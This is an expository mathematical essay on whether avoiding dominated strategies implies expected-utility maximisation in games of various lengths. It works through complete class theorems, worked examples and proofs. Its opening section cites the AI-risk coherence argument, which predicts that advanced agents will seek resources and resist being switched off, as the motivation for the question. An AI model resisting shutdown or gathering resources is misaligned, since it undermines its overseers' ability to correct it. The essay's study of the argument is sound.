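# Does avoiding dominated strategies imply maximising expected utility in games of many turns?

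## The claim and the three kinds of game length

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and statistics of how to choose when the consequences are uncertain. An agent who follows it assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of a plan is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected-utility maximiser picks a plan with the highest expected utility.

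A weaker standard, which needs no probabilities, is to avoid dominated plans. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. In some settings, meeting this standard implies maximising expected utility. The statistician Abraham Wald first proved a result of this kind, now known as the complete class theorem. In a single decision with finitely many possible states of the world, and under some further conditions, anyone who avoids dominated plans chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would, for some assignment of probabilities. It is much less obvious that the implication holds for most agents, who act, observe and act again, often without knowing how many turns remain.

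### The coherence argument

The question matters partly because of an argument about artificial intelligence. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2019) wrote that many "coherence theorems" point to the conclusion that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour must have preferences that are consistent in a matching sense. He applied the idea to a powerful machine intelligence, which would have to look coherent to humans because they could not see any mistakes it made.

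The argument has two premises. The first is that, by the coherence theorems, an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it behaves as an expected-utility maximiser. The second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies. It follows that such agents will behave as expected-utility maximisers, and many writers on AI risk therefore expect them to seek resources and resist being switched off.

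A related argument still appears in *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians that gives two reasons to expect agents to maximise expected utility. The first is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, which derives a utility function from four axioms about preferences between lotteries. The second is that competition may, over time, weed out agents with cyclic preferences. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap around the cycle, and will end up with the item it started with and less money.

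In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) denied the first premise, even in the weak version that every agent that cannot be represented as an expected-utility maximiser will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. He argued that no theorem people cite establishes this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Leonard Savage's, which derives probabilities as well as utilities, start from axioms about preferences and do not involve dominance. Dutch book arguments, which show how a bookmaker can exploit someone with inconsistent degrees of belief, do concern sure losses, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominance, but its proof assumes complete preferences, meaning that the agent ranks any two outcomes or counts them as tied, and Thornley doubts that advanced agents must have such preferences.

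Some readers thought this was a dispute about terminology. One commenter replied that a coherence theorem is any proof that an agent who follows certain principles will have a certain property, and that hardly anyone held the view Thornley was criticising. Thornley answered that coherence theorems do exist under this looser definition, but that the first premise of the argument is still false. He did accept, as a theorem, the more guarded statement that an agent must be representable as maximising expected utility if it has complete and transitive preferences and does not pursue dominated strategies. (Preferences are transitive if someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C.) That statement does not specify how many turns the agent has or how many states the world might be in.

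### A conjecture about games

Valdes (2023) posted *Let's look for coherence theorems* on the internet forum LessWrong on 7 May 2023, less than three months after Thornley's post. Valdes complained that the disputed claim was too vague to disprove, and replaced it with a conjecture about games.

Each game has one player, who knows the rules. Everything that affects the outcome and that the player does not know at the start belongs to a *hidden state*. This includes the results of any future dice rolls, so nothing is left to chance once play begins. On each turn, the player receives a piece of information that depends on the hidden state and the player's earlier actions, and then acts. Formally, every game has infinitely many turns, but the rules can represent a finite game by making passing the only legal move after the last turn that matters. The hidden state and the full sequence of actions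 determine the outcome.

A *strategy* prescribes an action for every turn, given everything the player has observed and done so far, all of which the player remembers. Strategies in this model are deterministic (the player never chooses at random), so the strategy and the hidden state together determine the whole run of the game. The notation σ(*s*) means the outcome of strategy σ in hidden state *s*.

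Valdes assumes little about the player's preferences. They form a partial order, so some pairs of outcomes may be unranked, but the rankings that exist must be transitive. Even transitivity is contested, because Thornley holds that exploitation arguments rule out only cycles of strict preference, which does not guarantee transitivity. Valdes finds transitivity plausible enough to assume.

With this in place the two standards become exact.

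- A strategy τ *dominates* σ if τ(*s*) is at least as good as σ(*s*) in every hidden state *s*, and better in at least one. A strategy that no available strategy dominates is *undominated*; statisticians call it admissible.
- A strategy σ *maximises expected utility* if there are a *prior* P, which assigns probabilities to the hidden states before play begins, and a utility function *u*, which gives a higher number to any outcome the player prefers, such that no strategy has a higher average of *u*(σ(*s*)), weighted by P(*s*), than σ does. Statisticians call such a strategy a Bayes strategy.

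The conjecture is that every undominated strategy maximises expected utility for some prior and some utility function of this kind. Call this *the link*.

Valdes illustrates the model with a small dice game. Someone rolls a twenty-sided die and tells the player only the last digit, so a player who hears "2" knows the roll was 2 or 12. The player may pass, for an outcome of 0, or bet a point. After a bet, the die is rolled again, and the player gains a point if the second roll is higher than the first and loses one otherwise. The hidden state is the pair of rolls, which has 400 possible values. The player can hear ten different digits and has two options for each, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies.

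Suppose first that the dice are fair and that the player values every point equally. After a first roll of *r*, the chance of winning a bet is (20 − *r*)/20. A digit of 3 means the roll was 3 or 13, so the chance is either 17/20 or 7/20. The average is 12/20, which makes the bet worth taking. By the same calculation, the bet is also worth taking on 1, 2 and 4, not worth taking on 6 to 9 or 0, and exactly even on 5.

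Dominance is far less selective. Any two different strategies disagree on some digit, where one bets and the other passes. The bet wins in some states with that digit and loses in others, so neither strategy dominates the other. All 1,024 strategies are therefore undominated, including the perverse one that bets only on 9 and 0. The link still holds for every one of them. For any given strategy, choose one state for each digit and give it a tenth of the probability. If the strategy bets on that digit, choose a state in which the bet wins, and if it passes, choose one in which the bet loses. Under this prior the strategy gets the best available result in every state that has any probability, so it maximises expected utility. The prior is absurd for fair dice, but the definition does not require a sensible one. Maximising expected utility in this sense therefore requires quite little of a player,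 and the link fails only in a game where some undominated strategy does not maximise expected utility under any choice of prior and utilities.

The implication also does not hold in reverse, since a strategy can maximise expected utility and still be dominated. For example, suppose the dice game had a third option, which is to hand over a point. A strategy that does this on the digit 7 is dominated, because passing is always better, but it can still maximise expected utility for a player whose prior gives the digit 7 zero probability.

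### One turn, a fixed maximum, no maximum, no end

Valdes sorts the possible versions of the conjecture by how long the games last. A run is over once no further action can change its outcome.

In a *one-turn game* only the first action matters. The dice game is an example.

A *bounded game* has a maximum number of turns. An example is a ten-question quiz in which the contestant may leave with the winnings after any answer. The usual mathematical models of agents often describe bounded games. Levine's model, for instance, has finitely many states, observations and actions, and runs for a set number of time steps.

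In a *finite but unbounded game*, every run is meant to end, but there is no upper limit on the number of turns a run can take. For example, the player might name any whole number *N* and then have *N* further turns. Chess on an infinite board provides a purer example. *The mate-in-n problem of infinite chess is decidable* (2012) describes positions with Black to move in which each of Black's moves allows White to force mate within some definite number of moves, but that number has no upper limit across Black's possible moves, so Black can delay mate for as long as he likes but cannot avoid it.

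An *endless game* is one in which infinitely many choices can affect the outcome. An example is living off a fund with no closing date and deciding every year how much to spend.

The course notes *Unbeatable Strategies* call a game finite if its maximum number of moves is fixed in advance, which makes it a bounded game in the terms above. Other writers call a game finite if every run ends. If the player has finitely many options on each turn and there are finitely many hidden states, any game whose runs all end is also bounded, so the two usages agree. If some hidden state allowed arbitrarily long runs, at least one of its finitely many first moves would have to begin arbitrarily long runs. After that move, the same would be true of some second move, then some third, and so on. Together these moves would form a run that never ends, which contradicts the assumption that every run ends. So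 each hidden state has a maximum run length, and the largest of these finitely many maxima is a bound for the whole game. This argument is an instance of a lemma that Dénes Kőnig published in 1927.

A game can therefore lack a maximum only if it has infinitely many options on some turn, infinitely many hidden states, or a run that never finishes. Games with runs that never finish are common. If the player can stop or continue on every turn, without limit, one strategy is to always continue, and the rules must specify an outcome for it even if nobody is supposed to play that way.

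### Three verdicts

Valdes holds that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximising expected utility in one-turn games, and that this follows from the complete class theorem. But a result about single decisions is too narrow to support a claim about agents in general. He did not know whether the implication holds for bounded games, and wondered whether they might reduce to one-turn games. It fails for games that are finite but unbounded. His counterexample is a bet against a hidden integer, in which refusing to play is undominated but does not maximise expected utility under any combination of prior and utility function. The player ranks all three of the game's outcomes, so the failure is not due to incomplete preferences. The counterexample also refutes the conjecture in its general form.

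Each of these verdicts needs qualification. Seven months after the post, Guarino (2023), in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, proved a complete class theorem for finite games of several turns in which each player ranks all the outcomes, which bears directly on the case that Valdes left open. The other two verdicts are hard to reconcile. Valdes remarks that the counterexample amounts to refusing a bet or else naming one integer, which a player could do in a single turn, so the length of the game may not be what breaks the link between avoiding dominated strategies and maximising expected utility.

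One reader of the post blamed the definition of dominance. Refusing the bet is undominated only because the player could lose, however good the odds and however large the prize, and the reader thought that a player who turns down every good bet for that reason is surely making a mistake. Valdes granted that it might be too ambitious to cover all undominated strategies. But he replied that the complete class theorem uses the same condition, and that appealing to good odds assumes the player already has probabilities, which the theorem is supposed to prove. His reply seems right as far as the conjecture is concerned. Another reader guessed that in richer environments most undominated strategies would come close to maximising expected utility. That may be so, but "most" has no clear meaning for an infinite set of strategies without a way of measuring it, and the resulting claim would be much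 weaker than the one in the coherence argument.

Whether a game has any undominated strategies is also a separate question from whether all such strategies maximise expected utility. A game with finitely many strategies always has at least one undominated strategy. A search can start from any strategy and repeatedly move to one that dominates the current one. Each move is an improvement, so the search never revisits a strategy and must end at an undominated one. With infinitely many strategies, the search may never end. For example, if a player names a whole number and receives that many points, naming a larger number is always better, so every strategy is dominated. The link between being undominated and maximising expected utility then holds vacuously. But the coherence argument's second premise, that advanced agents avoid dominated strategies, cannot hold in this game, because agents have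 no undominated strategy to choose.

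## A single decision with finitely many hidden states

In a one-turn game, the player's strategy and the hidden state together determine the payoff. If there are *N* hidden states and the player's utilities are known, each strategy can be written as a list of *N* payoffs, one for each state. This is also true when the player observes something before acting, as in the dice game, because a strategy specifies what to do after every possible observation and so still has exactly one payoff per state. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in *N*-dimensional space, so whether avoiding dominated strategies implies maximising expected utility becomes a question of geometry.

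Suppose there are two hidden states and three options, A = (4, 0), B = (0, 4) and D = (3, 2), with the payoff in state 1 written first. A is a bet on state 1, B is a bet on state 2, and D is a compromise. None of them dominates another. If state 1 has probability *p*, the expected utilities are 4*p* for A, 4 − 4*p* for B and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* for D. D does at least as well as A when *p* ≤ 2/3, and at least as well as B when *p* ≥ 2/5, so it maximises expected utility when *p* is between 2/5 and 2/3. A is best when *p* is above that range, and B is best when it is below.

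The player can also randomise. In each state, a lottery's payoff is the average of its options' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, so an even chance of A or D has payoffs (3.5, 1). On a graph, the lotteries between two options fill the line segment that joins them, and the lotteries among all three fill a triangle. Both sets are *convex*, meaning that each contains the whole segment between any two of its points.

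A prior sets the slope of the lines of equal expected utility on this graph. At even odds, the two payoffs have a constant sum along each line. That sum is 5 at D and 4 at A and B, so the rest of the triangle lies below the line through D. The general proof shows that such a line exists for any undominated strategy.

### The proof

The finite version of the complete class theorem applies when there are finitely many hidden states, the player can randomise among the available strategies, and the player values a lottery at its average utility. Under these conditions, a strategy maximises expected utility for some prior if no other strategy, randomised or not, dominates it.

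Let *K* be the set of payoff lists that the player can obtain, including by randomising, and let *x* be the payoff list of an undominated strategy. Let *Q* be the set of all lists that are better than *x* in every state, whether or not the player can obtain them. Both sets are convex. They do not overlap, because any list in both would come from an available strategy that dominates the one yielding *x*.

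The separating hyperplane theorem guarantees that any two convex sets of this kind have a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) with one set on each side, though either set may touch it. This means there are weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, not all zero, and a constant *c*, such that the weighted sum of payoffs is at most *c* for every list in *K* and at least *c* for every list in *Q*.

None of the weights can be negative. *Q* contains lists with arbitrarily high payoffs in any given state, so if a state had a negative weight, a high enough payoff there would push the weighted sum below *c*. Dividing the weights by their total therefore gives a prior.

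It remains to show that *x* is best under this prior. Adding any small amount to every payoff in *x* gives a list in *Q*, whose weighted sum is at least *c*. As the amount shrinks to zero, this sum approaches the weighted sum of *x*, which must therefore also be at least *c*. But *x* is also in *K*, and no list in *K* has a weighted sum above *c*. So the weighted sum of *x* is exactly *c*, and no available strategy does better.

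Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, call this the classical approach and illustrate it with a two-state example similar to the one above. The proof doesn't depend on the number of options, so there may be infinitely many. It assumes that *x* is undominated, but needs only the slightly weaker condition that no strategy is better than *x* in *every* state.

### From a prior back to dominance

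A strategy that maximises expected utility under a prior that is positive on every state is undominated. A strategy that dominated it would do at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Since that state has positive probability, the dominating strategy would have higher expected utility, which is impossible because the original strategy already maximises it.

This argument fails if the prior gives some state zero probability, as in the dice game with the option of handing over a point. Similarly, if E = (4, 1) is added to the earlier three options, A maximises expected utility for someone who is certain of state 1, even though E dominates it. But a strategy that is the only maximiser under some prior is undominated, even if that prior gives some states zero probability, as Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) note in *Admissibility is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals*.

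Cheng and Börgers show that when there are finitely many options, every undominated strategy maximises expected utility under some prior that gives every state positive probability. Any strategy that maximises expected utility under such a prior is also undominated, so the two conditions are equivalent. They remark that the statistical literature seems to have overlooked this result, although the game theorist David Pearce had proved the corresponding result for games in 1984.

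With infinitely many options, some undominated strategies maximise expected utility only under a prior that gives some state probability zero. Suppose the player picks an angle between 0 and 90 degrees and receives its cosine in state 1 and its sine in state 2. An angle of 0 gives (1, 0) and is undominated, because every other angle gives less than 1 in state 1. If state 1 has probability *p*, the angle with the highest expected utility is the one whose tangent is (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 0 only if *p* = 1. Choosing 0 therefore does maximise expected utility, but only for a player who is certain of state 1.

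### Wald's version

Wald worked with losses instead of gains. The *risk* of a statistical procedure is its expected loss from wrong decisions, given the true value of an unknown parameter. A *Bayes procedure* minimises average risk for some prior. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved that, "under some weak conditions", for every other procedure there is a Bayes procedure whose risk is at least as low for every value of the parameter.

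Suppose a procedure outside the class were undominated. Its counterpart in the class could not have a lower risk anywhere, so the two would have equal risk everywhere. They would then have equal average risk under every prior, so the outside procedure would be a Bayes procedure after all.

*Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) treats the case of finitely many possible distributions and decisions. A class of procedures is *complete* if every procedure outside it is dominated by one inside, and *minimal complete* if it also contains no smaller complete class. In the finite case, the minimal complete class is the set of undominated procedures. Duanmu and colleagues point out that with infinitely many hidden states, theorems of this kind depend on strong assumptions of compactness and continuity.

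Wald's hidden states specify less than those in Valdes's model. The parameter determines how likely each observation is, but not which one occurs, and the risk is already an average over observations. For a statistician who knows that the dice are fair, the dice game therefore has only one hidden state. Each strategy's payoff is then a single number, and only the strategies with the highest payoff are undominated. There are two of these, and they differ only on the digit 5, where the bet is even. With Valdes's hidden states, every strategy is undominated. How much dominance rules out therefore depends on how much of the uncertainty the player has already converted into probabilities.

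### What a coin flip adds

If a poor but safe option, C = (1, 1), replaces D, neither A nor B dominates C, because each gives 0 in one state. Yet no prior makes C best. The expected utilities of A and B are 4*p* and 4 − 4*p*, which average 2, so at least one of them is 2 or more, while C's is always 1. If the player must choose A, B or C without randomising, C is therefore undominated but does not maximise expected utility. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) has a similar example, in which a strategy is never a best response although no other single strategy dominates it.

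Flipping a fair coin between A and B gives (2, 2) in expectation, which dominates C. So C is not a counterexample if the player can randomise.

A second proof of the theorem, which Cheng and Börgers adapt from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, finds the dominating lottery directly. Under a given prior, A leads C by 4*p* − 1 and B leads C by 3 − 4*p*. As *p* rises from 0 to 1, this pair of leads traces a line segment from (−1, 3) to (3, −1). C is not best under any prior, so the segment has no point where both leads are zero or negative. A line therefore separates the segment from the region of such points. The line's coefficients give weights to the options instead of the states, so they form a lottery. Equal weights work here because the two leads always average 1, which means that a coin flip between A and B is better than C by 1 under every prior. The space containing the segment has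 one dimension for each rival to C, so this proof requires finitely many options but not finitely many hidden states.

Assigning the coin flip utilities of (2, 2) assumes that the player values an even chance of 4 or 0 as much as a sure 2. This means the player already maximises expected utility when the odds are known. The classical theorem supplies a prior that extends this behaviour to cases where the odds are unknown, but it does not explain why the player averages utilities.

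Valdes's model has no such assumption. The result of a coin flip is part of the hidden state, so the two states become four: state 1 with heads, state 1 with tails, state 2 with heads and state 2 with tails. A player who chooses A on heads and B on tails gets 4, 0, 0 and 4 in these states, while C gives 1 in each. The coin flipper does worse than C in two of the four states, so C remains undominated. Valdes cited the complete class theorem for one-turn games, but the classical version does not cover cases like this.

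### When the outcomes are only ranked

The conjecture still holds here because it allows any utility function that respects the player's ranking of the outcomes. The payoffs 0, 1 and 4 only rank the outcomes as worst, middle and best, so the player could instead assign them utilities of 0, 3 and 4. With these utilities and even odds, C is the best option.

| Option | Utilities 0, 1, 4 | Average at even odds | Utilities 0, 3, 4 | Average at even odds |
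|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 2 | (4, 0) | 2 |
| B | (0, 4) | 2 | (0, 4) | 2 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1 | (3, 3) | 3 |

The new utilities describe a more cautious player, who cares more about avoiding the worst outcome than reaching the best. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) prove in *The comparative statics of dominance* that every undominated strategy stays undominated, in every finite problem, if the new utility within each state is a strictly increasing and concave function of the old one. Concavity means that each extra unit of old utility adds no more new utility than the unit before. They count a strategy as dominated if any lottery dominates it. No other change of utilities guarantees this result, except the trivial one that makes all outcomes in a state equally good.

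One direction of the proof follows from concavity. Under a concave change, the new utility of an average is at least the average of the new utilities, so any lottery that dominates a strategy after the change must also have dominated it before.

Convex changes to the payoffs, which make the player less cautious, can remove options from the undominated set but never add any. For example, squaring the payoffs of A, B and D gives (16, 0), (0, 16) and (9, 4). A lottery that picks A with probability 9/16 and B otherwise now pays (9, 7) on average, so it dominates D.

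For any undominated strategy σ in a one-turn game with *N* hidden states and finitely many ranked outcomes, we can explicitly write a suitable prior and utility function. Let the ranks be numbered upwards from 0 for the worst outcome, let *r*(*s*) be the rank that σ attains in state *s*, and let ε be a positive number no larger than 1/*N*.

- *Utilities.* Moving up from rank *k* − 1 to rank *k* adds ε*ᵏ*. Each step up is therefore worth only a fraction ε of the step below it.
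- *Prior.* The probability of state *s* is proportional to ε to the power −*r*(*s*). States in which σ does well are therefore the most probable.

If a rival does worse than σ in some state *s*, σ is ahead there by at least one step, worth ε to the power *r*(*s*). Multiplying by the weight of the state gives at least 1. In a state where the rival does better, its lead is at most the sum of all the steps above *r*(*s*). Multiplied by the weight, this lead is less than ε + ε² + ε³ + …, which equals ε/(1 − ε) and is at most 1/(*N* − 1). The rival can do better in at most *N* − 1 states, so its weighted gains add up to less than 1, and its weighted loss in a single state outweighs them.

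So σ has a higher expected utility than any strategy that does worse than it somewhere. A rival that does worse nowhere must tie with σ in every state, since otherwise it would dominate σ. Either way, no strategy beats σ. (With only one hidden state, σ simply attains the best available outcome.)

The utilities 0, 3 and 4 come from this construction with ε = 1/3, multiplied by 9. C has the middle rank in both states, so the construction makes C optimal by giving the states equal probabilities. A has rank 2 in state 1 and rank 0 in state 2, so the construction makes A optimal by weighting the states 9 to 1. Under the resulting prior of 0.9 and 0.1, A has an expected utility of 3.6, compared with 3 for C and 0.4 for B.

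The construction uses no lotteries, and with a small change it also handles infinitely many outcomes, provided that numbers can represent the ranking. Since σ attains at most *N* different outcomes, the utility function can jump at each of those and rise by negligible amounts everywhere else. The construction still requires the player to rank every pair of outcomes. It also requires finitely many hidden states, because no positive ε is smaller than 1/*N* for every *N*.

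The prior and utilities can be very strange, because they are tailored to the strategy. For the perverse strategy in the dice game that bets only on 9 and 0, with ε = 1/400, each state in which the strategy wins is 400 times as probable as one in which it passes, and 160,000 times as probable as one in which it loses. Avoiding the loss of a point is also worth 400 times as much as gaining one.

### Börgers's exact condition

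Being undominated is sufficient for maximising expected utility with some prior and some utilities, but the example of A and E showed that it is not necessary. In *Pure Strategy Dominance*, Börgers (1993) found the necessary and sufficient condition for finite games in which each player has a complete and transitive ranking of the outcomes. The other players' choices act as the hidden state.

In Guarino's restatement, a strategy is *Börgers-dominated* if, for every nonempty set of hidden states, some deterministic strategy dominates it when only the states in that set are considered. The dominating strategy may differ from set to set. A strategy is not Börgers-dominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some prior and some utility function that respects the ranking.

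If σ is not Börgers-dominated, it is undominated within some set of states. Applying the construction above to that set, and giving every other state zero probability, gives a prior under which σ maximises expected utility. Conversely, suppose σ maximises expected utility under some prior. Any strategy that dominated σ within the set of states with positive probability would have a higher expected utility, so there is no such strategy, and σ is not Börgers-dominated.

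The link for one-turn games is a special case, because an undominated strategy is undominated within the set of all hidden states. Börgers's condition also allows strategies that are dominated only because they do worse in states the player can rule out. For example, E = (4, 1) dominates A = (4, 0) overall, but not within state 1 alone, so A is not Börgers-dominated.

A strategy can be Börgers-dominated even if no single rival is better in every state. Suppose three strategies pay (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) in states 1 and 2. The second is better than the first in state 1 and ties with it in state 2, while the third ties with the first in state 1 and is better in state 2. Any prior gives positive probability to at least one of the states, and the strategy that is better there has a higher expected utility than the first, for every utility function that respects the ranking.

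## Games with a fixed maximum number of turns

In *Let's look for coherence theorems*, Valdes wondered whether bounded games might reduce to one-turn games. They do, because a strategy specifies what to do on every turn, whatever the player observes. The player could therefore make a single choice before the game begins, by giving a clerk a strategy to carry out, and the outcome in each hidden state would be the same. Dominance and expected utility depend only on these outcomes, so a strategy is undominated in the original game exactly when it is undominated in this one-turn game, and it maximises expected utility in one exactly when it does in the other.

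This reduction works for games of any length, including endless ones, but a maximum number of turns can keep the number of strategies finite. Suppose a game has three turns, and on each turn the player receives one of two observations and then takes one of two actions. There are two possible sequences of observations by the first decision, four by the second and eight by the third. That makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 decision points with two options each, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 strategies.

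This count leaves out instructions for situations that the strategy itself rules out, such as what to do on turn 2 after not taking the planned action on turn 1. Including them gives 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 decision points and about 4.4 trillion strategies. But two strategies that differ only in such instructions have the same outcome in every hidden state, so Guarino treats them as one.

A fourth turn brings the list to more than a billion strategies, and with ten turns the number has 616 digits. The list is still finite, which is all the following proof requires.

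### Infinitely many hidden states

A short game can have infinitely many hidden states. For example, the player may hear a forecast that says only "wet" or "dry", then have to prepare for tomorrow's rainfall, which could be any number of millimetres. The classical proof does not cover this game, because it treats each strategy as a point in a space with one dimension per hidden state. With finitely many strategies, the proof can use one dimension per rival strategy instead, as in Fishburn's argument about the coin flip.

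Assume that the player can randomise and values a lottery at its average utility. Let σ be a strategy that no other strategy, deterministic or randomised, dominates, and let τ₁, …, τₙ be the other deterministic strategies. In each hidden state, the *margin* of σ over τᵢ is the utility of σ minus the utility of τᵢ, so each state gives a list of *n* margins. A prior on finitely many states gives a list of average margins, and σ maximises expected utility under that prior exactly when none of these averages is negative.

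Let *M* be the set of all lists of average margins that such priors can produce. *M* is convex, because a mixture of two priors is also a prior. The lists with no negative entries form the non-negative orthant, which in two dimensions is the upper right quarter of the plane. We need to show that *M* and the orthant share a point.

Suppose *M* and the orthant do not meet. The orthant is a *polyhedron*, meaning that it is bounded by finitely many flat faces. If a convex set and a polyhedron do not meet, some hyperplane separates them without containing all of the convex set. So there are weights *w*₁, …, *wₙ* and a constant *c* such that the weighted sum of margins is at least *c* throughout the orthant, at most *c* throughout *M*, and strictly less than *c* somewhere in *M*.

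As in the classical proof, none of the weights can be negative. The constant *c* cannot be positive, since the orthant contains the list of zeros. The weighted sum of σ's margins is therefore zero or negative in every hidden state. It is negative in at least one, because an average below *c* requires a value below *c* in some state.

Dividing the weights by their total turns them into a lottery among the rivals. The weighted sum of margins then equals the utility of σ minus the average utility of the lottery. The lottery does at least as well as σ in every state and better in at least one, so it dominates σ. But we assumed that σ is not dominated, so some prior must support it.

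This argument depends on the orthant having flat faces. Ordinary separation of convex sets allows the hyperplane to contain all of *M*, in which case the resulting lottery might only tie with σ. Suppose σ has two rivals, one better in every state and one that duplicates σ. The margin over the duplicate is always zero, so the line where that margin is zero separates *M* from the orthant. But this line picks out the duplicate, which does not dominate σ. The stronger theorem guarantees a line that picks out the better rival.

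Finitely many states are enough for the prior, however many the game has. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in *M* is an average of at most *n* + 1 of the original lists. In the three-turn game, σ has *n* = 16,383 rivals, so some prior on at most 16,384 states supports it, even if the hidden state is a real number.

Duanmu and colleagues find a suitable finite set of states in a different way. Suppose that no lottery among the rivals ties with σ in every state. Each lottery then does worse than σ in some state, and lotteries with almost the same probabilities also do worse in that state. Since the set of lotteries is compact, we can choose finitely many states so that each lottery does worse than σ in at least one of them. The theorem for finitely many states then provides a prior on this set.

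### Valdes's question about bounded games

For Valdes's players, who do not randomise, the proof is even shorter if they rank every pair of outcomes. Since σ is undominated, every rival either ties with it in every hidden state or does worse in at least one. For each rival that does worse somewhere, choose one such state. This gives a finite set of states within which σ is still undominated. The explicit construction for ranked outcomes then gives utilities and probabilities that make σ optimal, and all other states can have probability zero. (As before, numbers must be able to represent the ranking.)

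So the answer to the question Valdes left open is yes, provided the player has complete preferences and each turn has finitely many possible actions and observations. The number of hidden states makes no difference.

A fixed maximum number of turns does not by itself guarantee that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximising expected utility. If a single turn can offer infinitely many actions, an action can consist of choosing a complete strategy for a much longer game. Any counterexample with unlimited turns therefore has a one-turn version with the same outcomes, as Valdes noticed for the bet against a hidden integer. So the claim that the implication holds for one-turn games also needs a restriction.

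If there are finitely many hidden states, the proofs for a single decision apply however many strategies there are. So in a bounded game where the player ranks all the outcomes, avoiding dominated strategies implies maximising expected utility if there are finitely many strategies or finitely many hidden states.

### Memory and randomisation

The proof with lotteries lets the player randomise once, by drawing a complete strategy before the game begins. Randomising on each turn is more natural. In 1953, Harold Kuhn proved that the two methods are equivalent in finite games if players remember everything they have observed and done.

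To turn a lottery over strategies into turn-by-turn randomisation, the player considers, at each decision point, only the strategies whose earlier actions lead there. The player then takes each action with a probability equal to the share of those strategies' total probability that belongs to the ones choosing it. For example, an even lottery between "A, then A" and "B, then B" becomes a coin flip on turn 1 and a rule to repeat the first action on turn 2. To turn turn-by-turn randomisation into a lottery over strategies, the player can make all the random draws in advance, one for each decision point, and write down the results as a single strategy.

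A player without memory can avoid dominated strategies and still fail to maximise expected utility, even in a game of two turns. Suppose the player names A or B on each turn. The payoff is 4 for naming A twice in state 1 or B twice in state 2, and 0 otherwise. A player who remembers the first choice can make it by flipping a fair coin and then repeat it, for an average payoff of 2 in each state. A player who forgets it, and cannot leave a note, has to randomise separately on each turn. Flipping a fair coin each time gives A twice with probability 1/4 and B twice with probability 1/4, so the average payoff is 1 in each state.

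For the forgetful player, this strategy is undominated. Let *q* and *r* be the chances of naming A on the two turns. A payoff above 1 in state 1 requires *qr* to be above 1/4, so the average of *q* and *r* must be above 1/2. Then (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) is less than 1/4, so the payoff in state 2 is less than 1. The same argument applies with the states reversed. However, no prior makes the strategy optimal, because its payoffs are those of option C in the earlier coin-flip example, while always naming A and always naming B give the payoffs of options A and B. The separation argument does not apply because the forgetful player's payoff lists do not form a convex set.

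The player also has to know the rules from the start, since nobody can write instructions for options they have never thought of. *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2023) studies players who may lack this knowledge, and represents their situation with a family of games instead of a single game. When these players repeatedly eliminate dominated strategies, the result can depend on the turn-by-turn structure of the game, because each decision point determines which games the player is aware of. This complication does not arise for Valdes's player, who knows the rules.

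### Following the plan

Unlike a clerk, who has to follow the instructions, a player can reconsider on every turn. A player who maximises expected utility and updates probabilities by Bayes' rule has no reason to depart from the plan at any point that had positive probability at the start.

To see why, suppose a plan maximises expected utility at the start of the game, and the player has a 10% chance of reaching a certain decision point. If another continuation from that point had 2 more units of expected utility, switching to it there and changing nothing else would raise the plan's expected utility at the start by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units. But no plan has higher expected utility at the start than the original, so there is no such continuation.

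This also lets the player find the best plan without listing every strategy. The player can work out the best action at each possible last turn, use those results to find the best action on the turn before, and so on back to the start. In the three-turn game, this means evaluating two actions at each of 42 decision points, or 84 actions, instead of comparing 16,384 strategies.

Expected utility at the start of the game does not depend on what a plan says to do in a position that has probability zero, because a better continuation there would add 0 × 2 = 0 to the plan's value. This is why, in the dice game, someone certain they would not hear a 7 could plan to hand over a point if they did. If they do hear a 7, they cannot use Bayes' rule to update their probabilities, because they would have to divide by zero.

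An undominated strategy never needs such a prior if the game has finitely many strategies. The proof for ranked outcomes chose a state for each rival, and it can also include a state for each decision point that the strategy might reach. The set is still finite, and the construction gives every state in it positive probability, so every one of those decision points has positive probability too. The same is true in the version with lotteries. Because the orthant is a polyhedron, it must meet the interior of *M* and not only its edge, and a point in the interior is always an average that gives some weight to any finite set of states we choose. (If *M* is flat, "interior" here means its interior within the line or plane that it occupies.)

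Zero probabilities can be unavoidable in larger games. If an instrument can show any real number, no ordinary prior gives positive probability to every reading. Infinitely many actions can cause the same problem. In the example where the player picks an angle, an angle of 0 is optimal only under a prior that gives state 1 probability 1. If the player then learns the true state on a second turn and has another choice to make, that prior does not help them choose in state 2.

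### Hammond's decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond approached expected utility through behaviour in decision trees, which are diagrams of possible sequences of choices and chance events. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, he summarises the three axioms of his 1988 work. First, the agent must have some behaviour in almost every finite decision tree. Second, the agent must make the same choice at any point whether that point is part of a larger tree or the start of a new one. Third, the results of the agent's behaviour must depend only on which results are possible, not on the tree's structure.

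Hammond proved that such an agent has a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that satisfies the *independence* axiom. This axiom requires that if the agent prefers lottery λ to lottery μ, it also prefers λ mixed with a third lottery ν to μ mixed with ν in the same proportion. If behaviour also varies continuously with the probabilities, the agent maximises expected utility.

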